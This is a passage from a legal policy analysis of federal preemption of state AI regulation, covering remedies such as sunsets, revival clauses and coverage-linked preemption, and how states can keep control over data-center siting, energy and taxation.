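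The Comptroller's office had a serious argument. Georgia's 2002 law had exposed investors who bought certain home loans to large damages, and a leading credit-rating agency refused to rate securities containing those loans. Lenders began to withdraw, and Georgia had to amend the law within months. The office also said that predatory lending was not common at national banks, and it added its own federal standard against lending based on a home's value without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. That standard was less detailed than the stricter state laws.

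Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White studied the result in *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (2012). They used records of individual mortgages from before and after the rule to see which borrowers later defaulted. The rule had freed national banks from strong state lending laws. It had changed little for national banks in states without such laws, or for independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law. The researchers used these differences to separate the effect of preemption from the general decline in mortgage lending.

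Suppose defaults on newly exempt banks' loans rose from 5 to 9 per cent, while defaults on comparable loans by other lenders in the same states rose from 5 to 7 per cent. The general decline in loan performance would explain two percentage points of the rise, and preemption could explain the other two. These figures are invented, but Ding and his co-authors found that after 2004, the loans national banks made in states with strong laws became riskier relative to the comparison loans.

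The study is good evidence that the state laws had been restraining some lenders and that the federal standard did not fully replace those laws. It does not show that preemption caused the financial crisis. Independent companies and other lenders not covered by the rule made most subprime loans, including very risky ones. The banks also did not receive their exemption at random. National banks and independent companies had different customers and sold their loans in different ways, so factors other than the rule may explain part of the gap.

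The comparison with AI is also imperfect. State lending laws prohibited certain loans, whereas the frontier laws mainly require developers to publish and report information. The effects of removing a fee limit may appear in default rates, but there is no similar record of incidents that developers stop reporting. Unlike AI developers, who cannot choose a different federal regulator, national banks could leave the Comptroller's supervision by becoming state banks. The Comptroller's office depended on the fees national banks paid, so it had a reason to please them.

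How slowly Congress corrected the problem may be the most useful part of this history. It narrowed the preemption of state consumer finance laws in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after millions of foreclosures. The new standard took effect in July 2011, more than seven years after the Comptroller's rule, and Congress kept the old preemption rules for existing contracts.

### *Mozilla v. FCC*: an agency that gave up its authority

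In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court reviewed an agency's attempt to stop regulating an industry and prevent states from regulating it too. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites. In an order released in January 2018, it reclassified broadband as an "information service", a category over which it has much less power, and repealed most of the rules. The order also barred states from adopting the repealed rules or any stricter ones.

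The court upheld the reclassification but struck down the bar on state rules by two votes to one. It reasoned that the FCC could displace state law only with power that Congress had given it, and that the agency had given up the necessary power by reclassifying broadband. The FCC's policy of favoring a lightly regulated market could not preempt state law on its own. The court left open the possibility that a particular state rule might conflict with federal law.

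California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018 and began to enforce it in 2021. A federal appeals court refused to block it in 2022. The FCC restored federal rules in 2024, but another appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Californians kept their protection throughout because the state law did not depend on the FCC.

States could cite *Mozilla* to challenge an Under Secretary who exceeded the authority granted by the FRONTIER Act. If the Under Secretary released a developer from federal coverage and then issued a regulation barring states from requiring that developer to have a shutdown switch, a court would ask which provision authorized the ban. Section 9(b) does not cover shutdown switches, and section 3(f) authorizes only changes to thresholds.

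A similar dispute has already begun over the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the commission in July that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

But California could not rely on *Mozilla* in the case of the missing incident report of March 2030. Congress would have enacted section 9(b), so its bar on state rules would not depend on how much authority the Under Secretary had kept. As in the Puerto Rico bankruptcy case, a court would probably enforce the bar even if nothing replaced the state rule. For the bar to depend on the federal duty, Congress would have to say so in the Act.

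### A three-year sunset

The simplest link is an expiry date, such as the one in the Great American AI Act draft, which would have ended the bar on state rules three years after enactment. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions an expiry only for the bar, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the federal transparency and audit duties would have ended too.

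If the bar on state rules expired but the federal duties continued, states would regain their powers. If both expired, developers would owe only what state law required, but states would be free to act. In *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988), the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico regulate petrol prices after federal controls had expired. Oil companies argued that Congress had wanted a free market, but the Court held that preemption requires a federal text to support it.

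A sunset limits the harm from every kind of federal failure, but it ends the bar on state rules on a fixed date, whether or not the federal law has worked. A bar that had failed would therefore stay in force until the three years were up. Because the three years start at enactment, they would also run while the federal office was still writing its rules. With a three-year bar, the developer in the example would still have had no one to report to in September 2027, but California could have enforced SB 53 again from July 2030.

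Congress also tends to renew temporary preemption before it expires. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 placed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. A 1996 law barred certain state rules on credit reporting until January 1, 2004, and Congress removed that expiry date less than a month before it arrived. By then, companies had arranged their business around the federal rule and had a strong reason to lobby to keep it.

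### Preemption that waits for a federal rule

Congress could also bar state rules only once the federal duty takes effect. The federal motor vehicle safety statute works this way, barring a different state safety standard only while a federal standard on the same aspect of performance is in effect.

The Supreme Court applied that condition in *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995). People hurt in collisions with lorries sued the manufacturers for not fitting antilock brakes. The federal government had set a stopping-distance standard for lorries, but a court had suspended it and the regulator had never replaced it. The manufacturers argued that the lack of a standard was a federal decision that displaced state law. The Court disagreed, and the suits went ahead.

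In the FRONTIER Act, such a condition would close the gap after enactment. Developers would keep reporting incidents to California until the Under Secretary's channel opened, and Illinois could start its audits until the federal audit duty took effect. This would add little burden for developers, who would only continue what they already do. It would also give companies that want to be free of state rules a reason to press the Under Secretary to finish the federal ones.

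A bar on state rules that starts "when" a federal duty takes effect could outlast that duty, while a bar that applies only "while" the duty is in effect would end with it, as in *Myrick*. Even the second wording would not restore state rules for developers exempted when the Under Secretary raised a threshold, because the federal duty would still be in effect for other developers.

### Preemption only for covered developers

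Congress could close the threshold gap by changing the definition in section 9(d) so that the bar protects a developer from a state duty only if that developer owes the corresponding federal one. In the example, California could have enforced its incident rule from January 28, 2030, the day the developer left federal coverage. The change would also let states regulate companies that the Act has never covered, such as the self-driving car company whose duty to report collisions section 9 might otherwise block.

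Trahan's planned federal floor might produce much the same result without a separate clause. A state duty should still apply to a developer outside federal coverage, because it is more protective than no federal duty. That would depend on the final wording and on whether courts compare the two laws developer by developer.

The drawback is that smaller companies could face more rules than larger ones. A developer above the federal thresholds would deal with one federal office, while a start-up below them might have duties in several states. According to Keith, Schruers of CCIA warned at the December panel that some services could leave states where compliance became too difficult. Current state frontier laws mostly avoid this problem by reserving their heavier duties for large developers. Congress could require future state laws to do the same.

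### Automatic revival of state law

A revival clause would suspend the bar on state rules if the federal system failed in a way the statute specified. The Toxic Substances Control Act has had a similar provision since Congress amended it in 2016. Once the Environmental Protection Agency sets the scope for evaluating a high-priority chemical, states generally may not adopt new restrictions on that chemical. The pause ends when the agency publishes the evaluation or misses its deadline, which is three years with a possible six-month extension. The agency has often been late, so the provision has had practical effect.

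State legislatures might not have to pass their laws again, because preemption makes a state law unenforceable but does not repeal it. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that a federal bankruptcy act had only suspended Louisiana's insolvency law, which came back into operation when Congress repealed the federal act. Section 9(b) makes the status of laws that states pass while preempted less certain, because it says states may not "adopt" or enforce such laws.

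The triggers should be events that anyone can check, such as a missed deadline, a cancelled rule or a developer's exit from coverage. A trigger like "inadequate enforcement" would be closer to the real concern, but a developer would not know whether state law applied until a court ruled. Congress could instead use a rough sign of inadequate enforcement, for example by ending the bar on state incident rules if the Under Secretary failed to submit the yearly incident report that section 4(l) requires.

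| Remedy | Gap after enactment | Developer leaves coverage | Agency misses deadlines | Agency does not enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year sunset | Remains | Ends after three years | Ends after three years | Ends after three years |
| Bar applies only while the federal duty is in effect | Closed | Remains if others still owe the duty | Closed if the duty cannot start without the agency | Remains |
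| Bar protects only developers that owe the federal duty | Closed, if the duty must have taken effect | Closed | Closed if the duty cannot start without the agency | Remains |
| Revival after listed failures | Remains until a trigger occurs | Closed if listed | Closed | Partly closed by substitutes such as a missing yearly report |

The remedies work best together. A clause that combined three of them could read:

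> (1) Subsection (b) bars a State requirement on a developer only while the developer owes, and has a working means of performing, a corresponding duty under section 4 or 5 that has taken effect. (2) If the Under Secretary misses a deadline in section 3 or 4 by more than 90 days, subsection (b) does not apply to the subject concerned until the Under Secretary has complied for 90 days. (3) A State requirement that becomes enforceable under this subsection applies to a developer starting 90 days after the State publishes notice, and only to later events. (4) A State may at any time adopt a requirement that takes effect when subsection (b) does not bar it.

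Paragraph (1) would keep state rules in force at the start and restore them for developers that are no longer covered. The words "working means" address the case where the law imposes an incident duty before the reporting channel opens. Paragraph (2) would cover a later failure, such as a missed yearly report. Neither paragraph would help if the Under Secretary met every deadline but ignored the reports, so Congress might still want a sunset, perhaps of five years, to force a review.

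### Would revival destroy certainty?

Companies want preemption largely so that they can plan. A developer that had closed its state compliance office would object if three different reporting laws returned because of a federal delay it neither caused nor could have prevented. An Under Secretary who favoured state regulation might even miss a rulemaking deadline on purpose to bring the state laws back.

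A sunset is easier to plan for than a trigger because its date is known in advance. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, as supporters of the June draft, even though its preemption would have expired. The known date may help explain their support, which shows that some of the industry would accept temporary preemption, but not that it would accept preemption that might end without warning.

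Congress can reduce the uncertainty, most of which comes from the lack of warning. Raising a threshold already takes at least 180 days, so a developer would know well in advance that it would leave federal coverage. The notice in paragraph (3) would give the developer another 90 days, and it could not face penalties for reports it was not required to file at the time. It could also keep its federal framework and incident procedures, which would satisfy much of what current state laws require.

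Congress could reduce the uncertainty further by limiting revival to state laws in force when the FRONTIER Act passed, so that developers would know which rules might return. This would be a serious drawback for the states, since a 2026 incident rule might be badly out of date by 2032. A better compromise would let newer laws take effect after a longer notice period, perhaps a year.

Developers can fairly ask for one set of rules at a time. Their argument for regulatory certainty is much weaker when the federal duty has ended and they want the bar on state rules to remain, because they are then asking to be exempt from both federal and state rules. If Congress wants to exempt smaller frontier developers altogether, it can say so in the statute and defend that choice, instead of leaving the result to a threshold rule and a missing start date.

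## Can states keep control of data-center siting, energy and tax?

A federal law on frontier AI could also affect state powers that have little to do with reporting. States and cities decide where the data centers where developers train their models can be built, how much water they may use, when they may connect to the grid and how much tax their owners pay. The July text of the FRONTIER Act leaves nearly all of these powers intact. Other federal proposals do less to protect them, and some state demands for information could count as either energy regulation or AI regulation.

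### How a compute law can reach a building

Training computations run in particular buildings and use electricity there, so anyone who knows how much power a data center draws can roughly estimate its computing capacity. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a 75-megawatt data center would hold about 54,000 chips and could perform 10^26 operations in 54 days. Texas applies its special grid rules to customers that want at least 75 megawatts, so its grid planners already collect much of the information a compute report would contain.

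A federal AI law with broad definitions can reach local zoning. The 2025 moratorium covered limits on "AI systems", and its definition of a system included hardware. A town that refused permission for an AI data center would arguably have been restricting an AI system. Center for American Progress Action quotes a clause in the moratorium that exempted laws written to "streamline licensing, permitting, routing, zoning" and other procedures in ways that helped AI adoption. The clause would have let states make data centers easier to build, but developers could still have challenged laws that hindered construction.

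A federal reporting duty might also displace state energy rules by implication. If Congress required companies to report the location and computing power of their clusters, as President Biden's 2023 order did, and promised to keep the reports secret, a developer could argue that a public state register of data centers would defeat that secrecy.

### What states regulate now

State legislators introduced more than 200 bills on data centers in 2025 and enacted more than 40, according to *State Regulation Of Data Centers* (2026), a survey by the law firm WilmerHale. The bills covered electricity prices, water, siting, labour standards and national security.

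Texas passed one of the most detailed laws, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. A customer that wants 75 megawatts or more must pay at least $100,000 for an initial grid study, describe its backup generators, and disclose whether it is seeking a similar connection elsewhere in the state. That disclosure helps planners because a developer may apply in several places and build in only one. New large customers must also let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency.

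Governor Greg Abbott went further than these rules on August 3, 2026, when he told the Texas utility commission and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to stop approving data-center connections until they had audited every project in the queue. *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) reports that large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that data centers accounted for about 90 per cent of the requests. Each project must disclose its owners, tax incentives, and expected power and water use. The audit would cover up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*), and ERCOT aimed to finish it by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

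The pause is expensive for developers. Most large customers had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by July 24 to enter the planning study that ERCOT then postponed, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A 300-megawatt project would have committed $15 million. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explains that the directive covers cryptocurrency mining and cloud storage as well as AI. That breadth would help Texas if a company claimed that a federal AI law displaced the directive.

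In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 93, which would have required data centers to report their expected and actual water use to their water suppliers, but the governor vetoed it.

States also need information to apply their tax rules. Texas exempts qualifying data-center equipment from its 6.25 per cent sales tax if the owner invests at least $200 million over five years and creates at least 20 jobs, according to Saxena (2026), in *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*. The exemption is worth $62.5 million on $1 billion of chips, so tax officials have good reason to check what the company installed. In 2025, Minnesota ended the tax break on electricity for large data centers but kept the one on equipment for up to 35 years.

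States disagree about whether to restrict data centers. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that New York's governor imposed a temporary moratorium on new ones by executive order, while West Virginia barred its counties and cities from limiting them "in any way". A federal clause that preserved state authority would therefore not help a West Virginia county that wanted to refuse a data center.

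### The infrastructure carve-outs

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress not to preempt state zoning laws or state authority "to determine the placement of AI infrastructure". The same page recommends that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". The legal analyst Jakub Kraus points out in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (2026) that "determine the placement" seems to cover only a narrow set of land-use rules. The administration might therefore describe other data-center laws as regulation of AI development. That description would be hard to defend for a limit on water use, but less so for a cap on the power available for training.

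Executive Order 14365 has a wider exception than the framework it led to. Under section 8(b), as printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the president's advisers may not propose preempting lawful state AI laws "relating to" several subjects, including "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". This wording covers power, water and tax as well as placement. The framework, issued three months later, mentioned only zoning and placement.

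The words about permitting reforms limit the exception by letting the advisers propose faster permits that override state procedures, as long as the change applies to construction projects generally. AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* treats such a proposal as part of the administration's plan, but the order only allows it. Saxena reports that an AT&T executive argued at a conference in November 2026 for federal permitting rules that would supersede conflicting state requirements.

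Neither document binds Congress, and the order's exception applies only to the advisers' proposal. As the Regulatory Review notes, the order separately tells agencies to look for funding they could withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws, and that instruction has no exception for data centers.

The FRONTIER Act does not mention siting, energy or tax. There is little need to mention them, because zoning refusals, water permits and electricity rates fall outside all three subjects that section 9(b) covers.

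Incident reporting, the broadest of the three, could still lead to disputes over preemption. Suppose a state requires data centers to report fires and cooling failures, and a fire shuts down a model. A developer that owned the building could argue that the fire was a "safety incident involving an AI model" and that federal law therefore preempts the state rule. That argument is weak if the rule covers every data center, since section 9(c) protects laws that do not target AI developers. It would be stronger against a rule that covers only AI data centers.

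### Example: one figure for three purposes

Suppose a frontier developer owns a 300-megawatt data center and trains its own models there. Using the same assumptions about chips, the facility can perform about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in two weeks. Three state offices demand this figure under three new laws:

- **Grid planning.** The utility commission wants to predict how sharply demand will rise and fall as training runs start and stop.
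- **Tax.** The revenue department wants to confirm that the company installed the equipment for which it claimed a sales-tax exemption.
- **Catastrophic risk.** The emergency office wants to know how soon the developer could train a more dangerous model.

The table assumes that Congress enacts each text's wording and that the FRONTIER Act predates the three state laws.

| Purpose | White House framework | Exception in Order 14365 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
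|---|---|---|---|
| Grid planning | Stands if the law covers all large power users; uncertain if it covers only AI | Stands | Stands |
| Tax | Stands if the law covers all who claim the exemption; uncertain if it covers only AI | Stands | Stands |
| Catastrophic risk | Barred as regulation of AI development | Stands, on a literal reading | Probably barred |

The framework's zoning exception covers little here because none of the offices is deciding where the building may go. Whether the grid and tax demands survive preemption would depend instead on the framework's protection for laws of general applicability.

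The order's exception would protect even the emergency office's demand for computing capacity figures, because such a demand relates to "AI compute" whatever its purpose. The drafters were probably thinking of buildings and equipment. Congress should not copy the phrase unless it wants states to collect compute figures for safety purposes.

Whether the emergency office's demand survives the FRONTIER Act depends on section 9(a)(1)(C) of the House text, which covers a developer's disclosures about the "characteristics, capabilities, training, or deployment" of a model when they relate to catastrophic risk. The developer has the better argument that the section covers the demand, because the office wants the capacity figure only to help predict what the developer can train. The state could argue that a building's capacity is not a fact about any model. Under the floor that Trahan proposed in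 November, the demand would probably survive, because the July text contains no matching federal duty that could be stricter.

The answer would also change if the data center's owner were not an AI developer. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed barring large AI companies from owning both computing infrastructure and the AI systems running on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). If Congress adopted that idea, a state could ask the owners of the affected data centers for capacity figures for any purpose, as it could ask a company that only rents out computers.

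Even under the July text, the emergency office might get the figure by asking the utility commission for it, because Section 9(b) limits what states require of developers and does not address information sharing between state offices. A developer might then claim that the state had adopted the grid law as a pretext for collecting safety information.

### The nuclear cases on purpose

Courts have dealt with similar claims about nuclear power. The federal government controls radiation safety, but the Atomic Energy Act lets states regulate nuclear activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". The validity of a state law can therefore depend on why the state passed it.

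In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Two utilities sued. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court said that federal law would displace a moratorium based on safety. But it upheld California's, accepting the state's explanation that plants with nowhere to send their waste might have to close early, at great cost to electricity customers. The Court declined to look for a hidden motive, partly because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons and partly because a state could refuse new plants on economic grounds anyway.

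*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) left the role of motive less clear. Virginia had banned uranium mining, and a company with rights to the country's largest known deposit sued. It claimed that the state was really worried about radiation from processing the ore and storing the waste, which federal law controls. The company lost by six votes to three, but no opinion had a majority:

- Justice Gorsuch and two others refused to search for a purpose that the statute did not reveal.
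- Justice Ginsburg and two others agreed with the result because federal law did not regulate mining on private land. They thought the discussion of motive unnecessary.
- Chief Justice Roberts and two others dissented. They would not have let a state regulate a federal subject indirectly by banning a related activity.

A state that paused data centers to save water would have a strong case under either of the winning opinions, because its stated purpose is legitimate and the FRONTIER Act does not regulate where developers build. The emergency office's demand for computing capacity is different because section 9(a) covers its stated purpose. Justice Ginsburg's reasoning would not help the state there either, since the Act regulates disclosure about catastrophic risk.

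Some courts do examine motive. In *Entergy v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Vermont and New York, held that federal law preempted Vermont statutes that could have closed the state's only nuclear plant. Vermont gave economic reasons, but the court found many references to radiation in the legislative record, including a legislator's suggestion to find another word for safety. It is uncertain whether this approach survives *Virginia Uranium*.

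The nuclear cases fit the FRONTIER Act imperfectly because they concern a field that federal law occupies, whereas section 9 lists particular subjects. If a state openly refused a data center because it feared advanced AI, its purpose would be close to the Act's. But section 9(b) covers disclosures, audits and reports, so it would not bar a refusal to allow a building. The developer would need to persuade a court to infer preemption.

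### The telecommunications model

Congress took another approach to mobile-phone towers in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which preserves local control over their placement, construction and modification but limits it. A local government must decide on applications within a reasonable time and may not ban mobile service altogether. If it refuses a tower, it must do so in writing and support the refusal with substantial evidence.

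A town may not refuse a phone tower because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if the tower meets federal emission standards. Congress expected this objection because residents often worry about radiation from towers. A town can still refuse a tower because it is ugly or too close to houses.

Under this approach, judges examine a written decision, which is usually easier than working out why a legislature passed a law. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against Loudoun County, Virginia, because it had cited radio emissions as one reason for refusing an antenna, even though the county also gave lawful reasons. Other officials can learn from such a case to leave emissions out of their written reasons, even if they feel strongly about them.

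An AI version of the telecommunications clause could let a state refuse a data center because of noise, water or power, but not because of catastrophic risk from the models inside. Under the existing clause, a town loses the power to object to a tower's emissions only if the tower complies with the federal standard. Congress could likewise make a data center's protection from objections about catastrophic risk depend on the developer complying with its federal safety duties.

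### Where federal law already limits states

Even without an AI statute, federal law limits state control over electricity. Under the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, while states regulate retail sales, power plants and local distribution. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland subsidy for a new power plant because it effectively changed the price the plant received in a federally regulated wholesale market.

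Texas has unusual freedom because ERCOT's grid lies entirely within the state and is mostly outside the federal commission's control over rates and transmission, so its pause is a poor guide to what other governors can do. Much of Illinois, for example, belongs to PJM, a regional grid that the federal commission oversees. In December 2025 the commission ordered PJM to write new rules for large customers beside power plants, including data centers. Two months earlier, the Energy Secretary had asked the commission to set the terms on which customers above 20 megawatts connect to interstate transmission lines. A federal rule setting those terms could displace state connection rules even if an AI law expressly preserved state power over energy.

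Two Senate bills concern who pays for the grid. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would make data centers pay the full cost of the transmission upgrades they need, and Saxena reports that it passed a procedural vote on November 9. The Ratepayer Protection Act would require state utility commissions to hold hearings on similar standards, but would not require them to adopt the standards. *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), from the left-leaning American Journal News, reports critics' view that this makes the bill largely symbolic. However, there is a constitutional reason to require only hearings. The Supreme Court held in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982) that Congress may require state commissions to consider federal energy standards, but ordering them to adopt the standards would conflict with *Printz*.

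Federal land could give developers a way around local zoning. American Journal News reports that President Trump and his Interior Secretary have pushed for data centers on public land, partly for this reason, and that several Democrats have introduced or backed bills to stop such projects. Some state rules would still apply there. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit for a mine in a national forest. It distinguished environmental regulation, which the state could still apply, from land-use planning, which it assumed federal law had displaced. A data center on federal land might escape a county's zoning ban but still need the state's permission to draw water.

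### Would states use siting rules to regulate AI?

Some campaigners want to link data-center regulation to AI regulation. AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, writes that "AI regulation goes hand in hand with data center regulation", so that new facilities cannot serve technology that harms people. A developer could quote this in court to challenge a state data-center law, but a campaign group's aims are weak evidence of what the legislature intended.

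Officials have mostly given other reasons. New York's governor cited the environment and the economy, and Abbott cited the grid, water and energy costs. Public opinion is harder to interpret. An NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite found that AI and data centers weighed heavily on more than half of voters' choices in November, but it combined the two subjects, so it does not show whether voters objected to the models or to the buildings.

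Siting rules can greatly affect the industry whatever their purpose. Local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of data-center projects in 2025, according to the Regulatory Review, and Kraus thinks growing resistance could significantly slow AI progress. That concern is about construction policy, since steel plants and airports can also lose zoning disputes. Local problems such as water shortages remain real however important AI is to the country.

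Zoning would also be a poor way for a state to make models safer. A developer could train the same model in another state and still offer it to the first state's residents. The first state would lose the tax revenue and any influence over the facility.

Conditions on permits are a more realistic danger. A state might refuse a grid connection unless the data center's owner made every customer publish its safety tests. Section 9(b) would probably bar this condition if the owner was a developer. But the clause's literal wording would not cover an owner that only rented out computers, even though the condition would force customers to do what the state could not order directly. This gap is worth closing, and Congress can do so without touching ordinary decisions about land, water and power.

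### Wording that separates the two

Congress could add this clause to section 9:

> (1) Nothing in this Act affects the authority of a State or political subdivision over the siting, construction, water use, emissions, noise, physical safety, electricity supply or taxation of a data center, or its authority to require information for those purposes. (2) A State or political subdivision may not make a permit, grid connection, electricity rate or tax benefit depend on a requirement that subsection (b) would bar if the State imposed it directly on a developer. (3) A State office that receives information under paragraph (1) may share it with another State office that protects it equally well. (4) In applying this subsection, a court shall consider the content of a requirement and the State's officially stated reasons for it, but not the statements of individual legislators.

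Paragraph (1) protects the grid and tax demands in the example, even if they apply only to AI data centers. Its wording is limited to "this Act", so it would not weaken the Federal Power Act or any other statute. It would also leave disputes between states and their own counties to state law.

Paragraph (2) would block the condition on customers' safety tests. Because the paragraph refers to subsection (b), its effect would change with that subsection. If Congress turned section 9(b) into a floor, states could attach stricter safety conditions to a permit, since they could also impose those conditions directly. States that want to choose whom they supply with scarce power could still do so, as long as they did not use that choice to obtain safety disclosures that Congress had put off limits.

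Developers would probably dislike paragraph (3), because it lets an emergency office read a capacity figure that it could not demand. But sharing the figure requires no extra work from the developer. The main drawback is the security risk of another office holding details of a valuable facility, which the requirement of equal protection only partly reduces.

Paragraph (4) follows Justice Gorsuch's approach and would prevent courts from searching legislative records for a state's motives, as happened in the Vermont case. A careful state could still hide a safety purpose behind a grid rule. The harm would be small if the rule required only information that grid planners needed anyway. If it required the results of biological-weapons tests, a court could tell from the requirement itself that its purpose was not grid planning.

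Under the clause, a state that feared advanced AI could still refuse every new data center. Congress could ban refusals made for that reason, using the telecommunications law as a model, but officials could often cite water or noise instead. It would also be odd to forbid a county from citing catastrophic risk while section 9 left the state free to require a shutdown switch in every frontier model.
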